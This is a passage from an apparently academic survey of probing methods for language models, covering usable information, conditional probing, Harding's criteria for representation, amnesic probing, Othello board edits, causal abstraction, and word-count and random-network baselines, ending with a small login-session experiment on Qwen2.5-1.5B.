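where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A probe's expected loss in bits can't be lower than H(Y | R). Subtracting that loss from H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this account, there is no difference between a representation that encodes a task and a probe that learns it.

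Pimentel and colleagues apply this to a pattern of errors that Hewitt and Liang found. The larger tagging probe often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as the company name Dataproducts, as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe was flexible enough to combine separate cues, one for plural endings and one for names, into a distinction that ELMo may not make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that more flexible probes make fewer errors overall, so the way to avoid misreading the activations is to use an even better probe.

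Their definition has an awkward consequence. As Alain and Bengio had already noted for image networks, activations can't carry more information about Y than the input X does, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. For BERT, Pimentel and colleagues prove that the two amounts are equal, assuming that no two texts ever produce exactly the same activations. In that case some function recovers the text from the activations, and so

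I(X; Y) ≥ I(R; Y) ≥ I(BERT⁻¹(R); Y) = I(X; Y)

The first and last quantities are the same, so everything between them must be equal too. A perfect probe would therefore get as much information about any property from the raw text as from BERT. It would also get the same amount from any other network that gives different texts different representations, even an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we can learn about language from perfect probes, but not about the network.

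Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, on part-of-speech tags in eleven languages. A perfect probe would do at least as well with BERT, because BERT's activations determine the word and the word determines the fastText vector. But in Turkish, their probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the tag with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. They acknowledge that a network may make information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

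### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had already given a definition, which Pimentel and colleagues mention as a possible exception to the lack of one. The paper begins with the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages carry a lot of mutual information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone else until somebody breaks the code. Mutual information is the same before and after decryption, so it doesn't measure how useful the messages are to the reader.

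Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains about Y after seeing X is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the correct label y after seeing x. The usable information is the reduction in loss from seeing X:

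I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, processing can increase it.

Suppose a character in a story is equally likely to end up one step left of home, at home, or one step right of home, and the input gives the position as −1, 0 or 1. The label is whether the character is at home. A linear probe can favour one end of the line over the other but can't single out the middle, so the best it can do is give "home" a probability of 1/3 every time. Its loss is then 0.92 bits, the same as with no input, so the usable information is zero. Now suppose a network squares the position. Home becomes 0 and both other places become 1, so a linear probe can get its loss arbitrarily close to zero. Squaring raises the usable information from zero to 0.92 bits, while the mutual information stays at 0.92 bits.

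This view answers the data-processing objection by replacing mutual information with a different measure. The inequality holds for mutual information, but a researcher who asks what a network has done with a text wants to know what has become easier to predict. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) draw this conclusion in *Conditional probing*. They note that a function that assigns every sentence a unique whole number preserves as much mutual information as BERT does, but nobody would say that it represents grammar equally well.

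Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate when inputs have thousands of dimensions. For a limited family, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error when estimating usable information from a finite sample. The error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, and the bound is looser for more flexible families. Researchers have since applied the measure to newer models. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025), for example, uses it to follow information from the context through the layers of Llama models.

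### Conditional probing

The usual way to use a baseline B is to train one probe on B and another on the activations R, then subtract the scores. In terms of usable information, this gives

I_V(R → Y) − I_V(B → Y) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R)

Hewitt and colleagues show that subtracting the baseline's score can mislead. If activations carried a word's part of speech only when it could not be guessed from the word itself, they would add exactly the information the word lacks. But few words are ambiguous, so the activations would score worse than the word alone, and subtraction would give a negative result.

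Their solution is to let the second probe see the baseline as well. One probe reads B together with a list of zeros, and the other reads B together with R. The gain is

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

In the chest example, let B be the word counts and R the activations, and suppose that linear probes reach these losses:

| What the probe reads | Loss per story |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.00 bits |
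| B | 0.60 bits |
| R | 0.50 bits |
| B and R | 0.45 bits |

Subtracting the separate scores gives 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 bits, while the conditional gain is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 bits. The difference of 0.05 bits is H_V(Y | R) − H_V(Y | B, R), which is how much the word counts still help a probe that already has the activations. Subtraction underestimates what the activations add by this amount because it treats them as a replacement for the word counts.

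If the losses are the lowest possible, subtraction can understate the gain but not overstate it, because a probe that reads both inputs can always ignore B by giving it zero weight. Real probes only approximate the lowest loss. For the sentiment of a sentence at ELMo's first contextual layer, Hewitt and colleagues report 0.18 bits by subtraction and 0.17 by conditional probing, so at least one estimate must be slightly off.

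They used the method to revisit the puzzle about ELMo's layers, with the word-level layer as the baseline. For broad parts of speech, subtraction gives 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. Conditional probing halves the first layer's lead, so Hewitt and Liang were right that word identity distorts the comparison. In RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT with twelve contextual layers, subtraction suggests that information about parts of speech fades in later layers. Conditional probing shows that the part already available from the word fades, while the rest lasts much deeper into the network. For names and sentiment, the method did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

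*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single items. This measure is negative when the predictor would have done better on the item without the input. A researcher could use it to check whether activations help most with the stories whose vocabulary is misleading.

### What a gain depends on

A gain of 0.15 bits does not show that the network uses the information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes this point about all probing. *Representation in large language models* treats successful decoding as a test of whether the model could exploit the information. A gain also doesn't make a syntactic label semantic. Most of the results above concern parts of speech, so they are better evidence that the methods work than that any network represents meaning.

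The size of the gain depends on V as well as on the baseline. In the example of the character and the house, let B be the position and R its square. A linear probe gains 0.92 bits from R, even though R is computed entirely from B. A positive gain therefore shows only that predictors in V couldn't extract the information from the baseline, not that the baseline lacked it. Similarly, activations that only multiplied some word counts together might beat a linear word-count baseline.

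If V contains every function and B is the whole text, the gain is H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R), which is zero for every network, as Pimentel and colleagues showed. If V is too weak, its functions can't decode anything from any network. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about the form in which a network holds its information, and don't recommend a particular family of functions. A gain for linear probes is then evidence that the form is linear.

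Lee and Kondor try to narrow the choice of probes with a general principle. They prove that if two networks always give the same output scores, under mild conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear transformation and a shift. Conclusions about what the networks represent should not depend on which one the researcher probes, so the family of probes should stay the same under such changes. Among families that are linear in a fixed, finite number of adjustable weights, only the polynomials up to some degree meet this condition, and linear probes are the case of degree 1.

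The choice of degree is unsettled, and it affects the result. On a task about agreement between words, degree-2 probes beat linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC across several sizes of Pythia model, so linear probes would have missed much of the information. A higher degree can also make a gain disappear. The network's gain of 0.92 bits falls to zero with a degree-2 probe, because that probe can square the character's position itself.

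## The view that a representation must be used and can be wrong

A gain over a baseline shows that a network's activations make a property easier to predict. Philosophers of cognitive science usually require more than this to call a state a representation, because they use representations to explain behaviour. If a network outputs "the chest is empty" when the chest is full, one explanation is that it represented the chest as empty. That explanation works only if some internal state was wrong about the chest and affected the output.

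### Harding's three conditions

Harding splits a system into an upstream part, which turns an input s into activations h(s), and a downstream part, which turns h(s) into an output. In a language model, these could be the layers below and above some point. The system performs a task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Her three conditions for representing a property Z are information (the activations bear information about Z), use (the system uses that information to perform D) and misrepresentation (h(s) could in principle misrepresent Z for an input s in D).

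Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. In one invented example, BERT has learned to classify sentences by whether they are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. A probe that decodes "verb" from the activations supports only part of this explanation. For the explanation to hold, the later layers must also treat the word as a verb, and this must cause the rejection.

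The third condition excludes states that only carry information, as smoke does about fire. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) defines information as whatever one can learn from the causal history of an event, so information is always true. Suppose a state in a network is active after stories in which a chest ends up empty, and also after a story in which someone took a key from the lid of a full chest. If the state means whatever makes it active, it means "the chest is empty or the story contains 'took'", and it is correct both times. Any other story that activated it would just add another alternative to its meaning. A state that can't be wrong indicates nothing definite about the chest, so it can't explain why the network's output describes a full chest as empty.

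Whether the state is correct must therefore depend on something besides its causes. On Harding's account, an activation vector is incorrect if the later layers, working as usual, process the input as though it had a label that it lacks. If the network then answers that nothing is left in the chest, the state misrepresented the chest as empty. If the later layers use the state only to predict more words like "removed", it was probably about vocabulary and there was no error. Philosophers disagree about whether a state misrepresents anything when the part of the network that produces it works normally and only the kind of input has changed.

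*Representation in large language models* drops the third condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything, so the possibility of error does not help identify a representation. The disagreement may matter little in experiments. A state that carries imperfect information about chests and drives the answers will sometimes cause wrong answers, so states that pass the first two tests will often pass the third as well.

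A bigger difficulty is that surface features can also meet all three conditions. For example, a network could use a state that detects the word "took", and that state could activate by mistake. A researcher therefore still needs stories with misleading vocabulary.

### Standards for belief-like states

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a language model has something like a belief. They look for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output. They argue that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal, in reply to sceptics who say that models only predict the next word. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet they track the truth in some domains.

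"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four standards for when a model's internal tags of "true" and "false" count as beliefs, and a state can meet each standard to a different degree. Accuracy means that the tags are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Coherence means that the tags are logically consistent and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" gets the same tag as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Uniformity means that one method of reading the tags works across subjects, so a direction that stands for "true" in geography and "false" in arithmetic would fail. Use means that the tags guide what the model does.

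A probe's high accuracy does not show that it detects truth, because other properties coincide with truth in the data. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that used activations to classify statements as true or false, with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. The original data contained no negated statements. When they added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even for probes with some training on other negated sentences. Negation is a useful test because it reverses the truth of a sentence while barely changing its wording.

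Other coincidences are harder to remove. Researchers need settled facts to score a probe, and settled facts are also easy to verify online and widely believed. Testing for coherence avoids some of this problem, since a researcher who doesn't know the number of stars in the Milky Way can still check that a model doesn't label it both odd and even. But labels that track what most Westerners believe can be about as coherent as labels that track truth.

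Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard still allows a belief to be wrong. On their account, researchers start with true beliefs, and once they have a method that reads these reliably, they can use it to look for systematic mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein would not call a state a belief if it tracked truth badly and its errors made no difference to the model's performance.

### Removing a property

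One way to test use is to take a property out of the activations and see what the network can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, apply this idea to BERT. The removal starts with an ordinary linear classifier, which predicts the property from the activations h using weights w. The researcher then subtracts the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

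Now w · h′ is zero for every input, so that classifier always gives the same output. Another classifier may still succeed, because networks often store the same information more than once. Suppose plural nouns give the activations (1, 1), singular nouns give (−1, −1), and the first classifier uses only the first number, so its weights are (1, 0). The subtraction leaves (0, 1) for plurals and (0, −1) for singulars, which a new classifier can tell apart by the second number. The researcher therefore repeats the process until no linear classifier does better than guessing, which here takes two rounds.

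The last step is to put the stripped activations back into the network and measure how much worse it predicts words. Removing any directions does some damage, so a fair test compares the result with removing the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues report that a probe's accuracy on a property does not correlate with the property's importance to BERT's task.

If removing the directions makes predictions worse, the network was using something in them, though perhaps a different property encoded in the same directions. If predictions stay the same, the network may still use the property in a nonlinear form that linear classifiers can't find. Harding also proposes using removal to test whether a network uses a property, and adds interventions that modify or correct the activations to test for misrepresentation.

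### Editing a state: the Othello board

Editing a state tests a more specific prediction than removing it. If a researcher changes the state from one value to another, the network should behave as though the new value were true. The classic example uses Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip their opponent's trapped discs.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from legal games of Othello. The model was given neither the board nor the rules, but its predicted moves were almost always legal. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with a hidden layer were accurate. Probes of the same kind did poorly on an untrained network.

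To test whether the model used the board state, they picked a square partway through a game and changed its state in the model's activations, for example from black to white. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the altered board, then ran the later layers without changing the list of moves. If the model used the board state, it should now predict moves that were legal on the altered board. It mostly did, even for boards that no legal game could produce, which is hard to explain by memorisation of similar games.

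This comes close to meeting all three of Harding's conditions. The activations carry information about the board, and the model's predictions depend on that information. After the edit, the activations misrepresent the board that the moves imply, and the model predicts moves that suit the edited board.

The nonlinear probe might have worked out the board by itself instead of reading it from the activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes succeed if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Adding a direction to the activations was then enough to change the model's representation of the board.

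How well a linear probe works depends on how the discs are labelled. Let r be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when r × t is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can add r and t but can't multiply them, so it recovers colour poorly from a model that stores r. The first linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled discs by colour, while the model represented them by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

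Othello is an unusually easy case because its rules determine the exact board after every move. The researchers therefore knew the correct state and which moves should be legal after an edit. Stories about chests have no fixed list of legal continuations to check against.

### Information that does not reach the output

Other models do less well on tests of whether they use a representation than on tests of whether it can be decoded. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) found that the models it tested met several criteria for having concepts but failed those related to causality. Since then, researchers have made larger-scale comparisons between what probes can decode from models and how the models behave.

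In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained syntax probes on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The probes recovered the grammatical tree of a sentence, in which each word attaches to the word it depends on. They measured outcomes with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. If probes find the syntax that models rely on, models with better probe scores should do better on the pairs.

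The relation was weak. Scores on the standard probe accounted for about 5% of the variation among models (p = 0.117), and scores on a probe that also predicted the direction of each attachment accounted for none. Of the 13 grammatical phenomena in the benchmark, only agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to showed a significant relation, and only for two of the three syntax probes. Scores on a control probe that recovered similarities between word vectors, not syntax, could also correlate strongly with a single test. On some of the hardest sets, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the probe found the one attachment that should decide each pair, such as that of a subject to its verb. The probe's result for that attachment and the model's choice were both right or both wrong only 40% to 60% of the time.

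A study of 32 models can easily miss a modest relation, and the estimated slope was positive, with ten more points on the standard probe corresponding to about 1.3 more on the pairs. The regression also compares models with one another, so it doesn't test whether any single model uses the tree. The results for individual attachments are more damaging because they concern the same sentences on which the models succeeded or failed.

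Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, looked more closely at one construction. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. Always picking the name nearest to "leave" gives the right answer for the first sentence and the wrong one for the second. They used 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type. For each sentence, they compared the model's answer, the best linear probe, and a readout that applies the model's own final output step to its intermediate activations.

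The gap was largest when a small Qwen3 model answered questions about the "promised" type. It got 25.0% (6 of 24) right, while the readout got 66.7% and the probe 90.3%. The gap remained in a model with 14 billion parameters, which chose the right paraphrase 95.8% of the time on the "told" type and 58.3% on the "promised" type, although a probe scored 100% on both.

The comparison favours the probe because Lu and colleagues report its best score over all layers and several combinations of words, which they acknowledge makes the score optimistic. For one Gemma model, the best probe got 29 of 48 right. A single set of guesses would do at least that well about one time in ten, and the best of many sets would do so more often. A probe trained on the test verbs could also recognise "promised" and learn that the promiser leaves, even if the activations encode the verb but not who leaves. Lu and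 colleagues also test a version of the probe on verbs held out of its training.

In *Represented but misread* (2026), Laubrock compares probes with models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. One task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two groups well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse, lowering d′ by 0.34 on average. d′ is a measure of sensitivity that is zero for guessing and negative for a reversed ranking.

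A classifier that used only short word sequences also separated the texts well. The probes may therefore have detected style, so their success is not evidence that the models represented authorship as such. Even so, the models did not use this easily extracted information in their answers. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to the post-training data. Answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages, where they matched a news-trained probe of the base model. The extra training probably tied the answers to a cue that indicates opposite labels in news and chats.

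On a second task, judging whether statements with and without "not" were true, post-training had the opposite effect. Probes could identify which statements were true almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training fixed this. The earlier failure of truth probes on negated sentences may therefore be due more to those probes, or those older models, than to language models in general.

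Harding's second condition is relative to a task. A model that ignores some information when answering a question might still use it to predict the next word of a story. The wrong answers in these dissociations therefore show only that the information didn't determine those answers, not that the model never uses it.

### Steering without decoding

Interventions can also succeed where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model do a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Nadaf averaged the activations on 15 prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average on 15 prompts without them, and added the difference to the activations on new prompts. The study covered 12 tasks on six models, or 72 cases.

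Nadaf decoded with the logit lens, the same kind of readout that Lu and colleagues used. Steering counted as successful if the model got more than 10% of the answers right. Decoding counted as successful if, at some layer, the right answer was among the top ten candidates more than 10% of the time. Nadaf expected to find cases where decoding succeeded but steering failed, but there were only 3. In 10 cases, steering succeeded even though decoding failed at every layer.

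The choice of decoder explains part of this. A probe with a hidden layer could read the answer in 5 of the 10 cases, but no decoder that Nadaf tried could read it in the other 5. In a separate check that counted 14 such gaps, correcting for differences in scale and offset between layers closed only one.

Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. This gap may explain why steering worked where decoding failed. Nadaf concludes that the vectors carry instructions for a computation, not its answer. If so, the lens was used to look for "cold" when the vector had supplied something more like "give the opposite". Also, the activations Nadaf decoded came from prompts without steering. The undecodable cases are therefore weak evidence that a model can represent an answer that can't be decoded, but they show that an intervention can succeed where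 a decoder fails.

### When any network matches any algorithm

Causal abstraction extends the editing test from single states to whole algorithms. A researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate steps and checks whether interventions on the network have the same effects as interventions on the algorithm. In a common test task, the input is two pairs of items, and the right answer is "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and compares the two results.

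Suppose the network answers "yes" to A, A, B, B. The researcher also runs it on A, C, B, B and copies the activations that supposedly hold the left result from that run into the first. The algorithm now has a mismatch on the left and a match on the right, so it predicts "no". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the criteria of information, use and misrepresentation to this kind of match. A network that matches the algorithm closely but imperfectly may sometimes process two different items as it normally processes identical ones. It is then natural to say that the network misrepresents the items as the same, which may help explain a wrong answer.

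The left result may be spread over many activations, so researchers look for a reversible mapping φ that turns a layer's activations h into new coordinates φ(h), some of which hold the result. They swap those coordinates, then use φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. They train φ until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Most of this work has allowed only linear mappings.

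Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test is empty without some such limit. If a network solves a task, there is a mapping that aligns it perfectly with any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes that

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- every layer gives different inputs different activations
- at every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output
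- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that φ can use the activations as an index of inputs. A swap usually creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces, and φ can map that combination to any activations. By the third assumption, some activations produce the output that the algorithm requires, so φ can map the combination to those. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Pimentel and colleagues made a similar argument about perfect probes, and Pimentel is an author of both papers.

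The experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. On the matching-pairs task, a flexible mapping reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models on sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". Only the two larger models learned the task, but nonlinear mappings aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size.

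The obvious reply is to restrict the mapping. With linear mappings, accuracy on the largest Pythia model rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope. But linear mappings would miss any information that a network might store nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of them. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also have learned some of it. Control tasks address a similar problem for probes.

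Another restriction is that the mapping must work on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, the nonlinear mapping failed. The theorem shows only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from some examples and apply it to others. For claims about meaning, requiring the mapping to work on new material seems better than requiring linearity alone, because a mapping that works only for the names used in training may depend on those names.

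The Othello edits are less exposed to this problem than they first appear. Li and colleagues trained their probe to predict the board and used the moves only to test the edits. In the search for φ, by contrast, the network's output after a swap is both the training goal and the measure of success.

### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that many disputes come from using one kind of evidence to support another kind of claim. They apply a three-step scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to a model that refuses harmful requests.

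| Evidence | Supports | Does not support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation: activations predict whether the model refuses | One can decode refusal from this layer | This layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the conditions tested | This is the only mechanism, or it will work on new kinds of request |
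| Counterfactual: on one request that the model wrongly answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that case | The same change would work on other requests |

A successful edit shows that changing some part of a network is enough to change the output. It doesn't show that the part is necessary, because other parts might produce the same output. Joshi and colleagues therefore describe a direction that steers a model towards honesty as a "control handle". To say that the model represents honesty, one also needs evidence that the direction is specific to honesty and works across different kinds of input.

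They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic about individual runs, because a researcher can run the same prompt through the same network twice and edit the activations in only one run, whereas a doctor can't both treat and not treat the same patient. It is still hard to decide which other parts of the computation to hold fixed and whether the edited part corresponds to the concept in question.

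A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The figure depends on how the study classified words. For example, it treated "encodes" as a verb that can make a counterfactual claim, although it acknowledges that some researchers may use such verbs by convention and mean less.

Their scheme also reveals a limit that better interventions can't remove. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, those data can't be used to determine which one a direction represents. The same is true of meaning and wording. If "took" appears in every story with an empty chest and in no other story, a researcher can find a direction that separates the two groups and edit it successfully. The researcher still won't know whether the network was tracking the empty chest or the word.

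## How strong a baseline without the model has to be

The wording of a text usually predicts its label only some of the time. Few datasets are like the one in which "took" appears in exactly the stories with an empty chest, where that word predicts the label perfectly. Researchers therefore have to estimate how much of a probe's score the wording could explain. They can do this with baselines that don't use the model, but the probe's margin over a baseline can depend heavily on which one they choose.

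Probing a deep layer doesn't avoid the problem. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations for a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares many of its words but means something else. Throughout the models' layers, some distractors were closer to the sentence than the paraphrase was. This happened even in models trained to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Those models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but they struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

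### What each baseline rules out

The baselines below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Baseline | What it uses | What a probe that beats it may still depend on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commonest label | How often each label occurs | Anything in the text |
| Length and position | How long the text is, or how far into it the probe reads | Which words occur |
| Word counts | Which words occur, and how often | Word order, or similarities between words |
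| Short word sequences | Which words stand next to each other | Order over longer distances |
| Static word vectors | Which words tend to occur near each other in other texts | Order and context |
| Ceiling without a named feature | Everything except that feature | That feature, perhaps in a crude form |

A baseline that predicts the label from a story's length is hardly more demanding than one that always guesses the most common label, but it can catch embarrassing mistakes. If it takes several sentences to describe a chest being emptied, stories with empty chests will be longer, and a probe that detects only length will seem to detect whether the chest is empty.

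Word-count classifiers often weight their counts by a formula called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its simplest form, a word that occurs tf times in a text gets the value

tf × log(N / df)

where N is the number of texts and df is the number that contain the word. If all 1,000 stories contain "the", its value is always zero, because log 1 = 0. If 50 stories contain "removed", a story that uses it twice gives it a value of 2 × log 20, or about 6. A linear classifier then learns a weight for each word.

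Counting short sequences of words, known as n-grams, captures some of the word order that counting single words loses. For example, "dog bit" occurs in "The dog bit the man" but not in "The man bit the dog". However, n-grams miss connections between words that are far apart, and most possible sequences never occur in the training data, so the classifier learns nothing about them.

Single words can be missing from the training data too. If "grabbed" never occurs in the training stories, a word-count classifier can't use it, even if it has learned to give weight to "took". Static word vectors reduce this problem. An algorithm uses a very large body of other text to fit a list of numbers, often 300, to each word, so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. "Grabbed" ends up near "took", and a classifier can treat them alike. The vectors are called static because a word has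 the same one in every sentence. To represent a longer text, researchers usually average the vectors of its words, which again loses the word order.

*Probing Across Time* (2021) compared probes on RoBERTa with random guessing, a classifier on GloVe vectors (a widely used set of static vectors) and a classifier on random vectors. With random vectors, each word has a fixed but meaningless list of numbers, so the classifier can learn facts about individual words but can't extend them to similar words.

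All of these baselines share a weakness, which is that someone might build a better one tomorrow. A researcher who can name the feature in question can sometimes calculate a ceiling instead. Suppose ten stories each say that Ann put a key in a chest and that she took it out. In six of them she takes it out last, so the chest ends up empty, and in the other four she puts it back. A method that ignores order has to treat all ten stories alike, so it can get at most six right. In general, the researcher groups the items that differ only in the named feature and calculates

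ceiling = (1/N) × Σ over groups (number of items with the group's commonest label)

This limit applies to every method that ignores the feature, including methods not yet invented. On a finite test set, it tends to overestimate how well those methods perform, because it assumes they guess the best label for every group.

### Networks with random weights

An untrained-network baseline keeps the architecture and the probe but sets the weights at random. Probes on such networks can do surprisingly well. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) cites a 2017 result in which probes on an untrained recurrent network reached 80.7% on SST-2, a test of whether sentences are positive or negative. The same paper reports that probes on an untrained GPT-2 averaged 57.8% on its own sentiment data, with a best of 76%.

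Suppose every word has a random vector and a researcher averages the vectors over a text. The average is the word counts divided by the length of the text and multiplied by a fixed table of random numbers, so a linear probe on it is a linear classifier on word counts. Random layers mix the words together but keep some of this information.

*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) tested two multilingual networks on grammatical properties of words. Versions with random weights clearly beat always guessing the most common label, but did far worse than the trained networks. The paper warns that probes on random networks may pick up only low-level patterns, such as which word is present, so using them as a baseline could be misleading.

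*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests, parts of the salmon's brain seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper's equivalent of the salmon is a network known to contain no relevant mechanism.

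For the test, the researcher trains probes on B random versions of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random versions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to BERT with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they didn't score significantly better than probes on the random versions at any layer. Probes for part-of-speech tags scored significantly better than those on the random versions only at the middle layers. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because the probes had at most 900 sentences to learn from, and averaging the activations over each sentence favours information that word counts already provide.

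A third experiment tested how well probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The score was R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. In a small Pythia model, probes on the trained token vectors that enter the first layer scored about 0.45. When those vectors passed through layers with random weights, the score fell to about 0.38. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was highly significant by the last layers.

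An untrained network is a good baseline for finding out what training added, but training can add a great deal that isn't semantic. A network that had learned only which words occur together would easily beat an untrained one. A researcher who wants to make claims about meaning therefore needs a baseline built from word counts as well. The baseline's strength also depends on which weights are random. The 0.38 came from a network that kept its trained token vectors, so this baseline already contained much of what the model had learned about individual words.

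### Login sessions

A small experiment from August 2026, which has not been peer reviewed, used most of these baselines together. The researchers wrote simple rules for logging in to an account. Anyone can read, but writing requires a login. Three failed attempts lock the account for good, unless a logout resets the count first. A session can be in one of six states: logged in, locked, rule broken, or logged out with zero, one or two failures. The researchers generated about 4,000 sessions, with irrelevant turns mixed in, and ran them through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The text never names the state, and the third failed attempt produces the same error message as the first two, so the only way to know the account is locked is to count the failures.

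| Method | All positions | Positions where order decides the state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commonest state | 20% | |
| Classifier on the transcript's words | 76.9% | 53% |
| Ceiling for methods that ignore order | | 60.4% |
| Linear probe on the activations | 88.6% | 80.8% |

The 68.6-point gap over the most common state is large but weak evidence, since the transcript's words account for most of it. The 11.7-point gap over the word classifier is better evidence, though a better text classifier might close it. No method that ignores order can exceed the ceiling, so the 20.4-point gap above it means the activations must carry some information about the order of events.

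Whether someone is logged in usually depends on whether a login or a logout came last, so a network that tracked recent events could beat the ceiling without following the rules. A classifier given the last few events in order would be a good test of this.

Untrained networks scored much lower, and their scores fell in deeper layers. The researchers also trained probes on arbitrary labels tied to the phrasing of the transcripts. These probes showed that some of the early layers' high scores came from memorised templates. The researchers therefore did most of their analysis at layer 18, even though accuracy was highest at layer 4.

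The probe had trouble with counting. It identified "two failures" 70% of the time, compared with 96% for states such as "logged in", and often confused "two failures" with "locked". When it had to choose between these two states at positions where order mattered, it was right 50.8% of the time. No layer did meaningfully better, and stating the rules in the prompt raised accuracy only to 56%.

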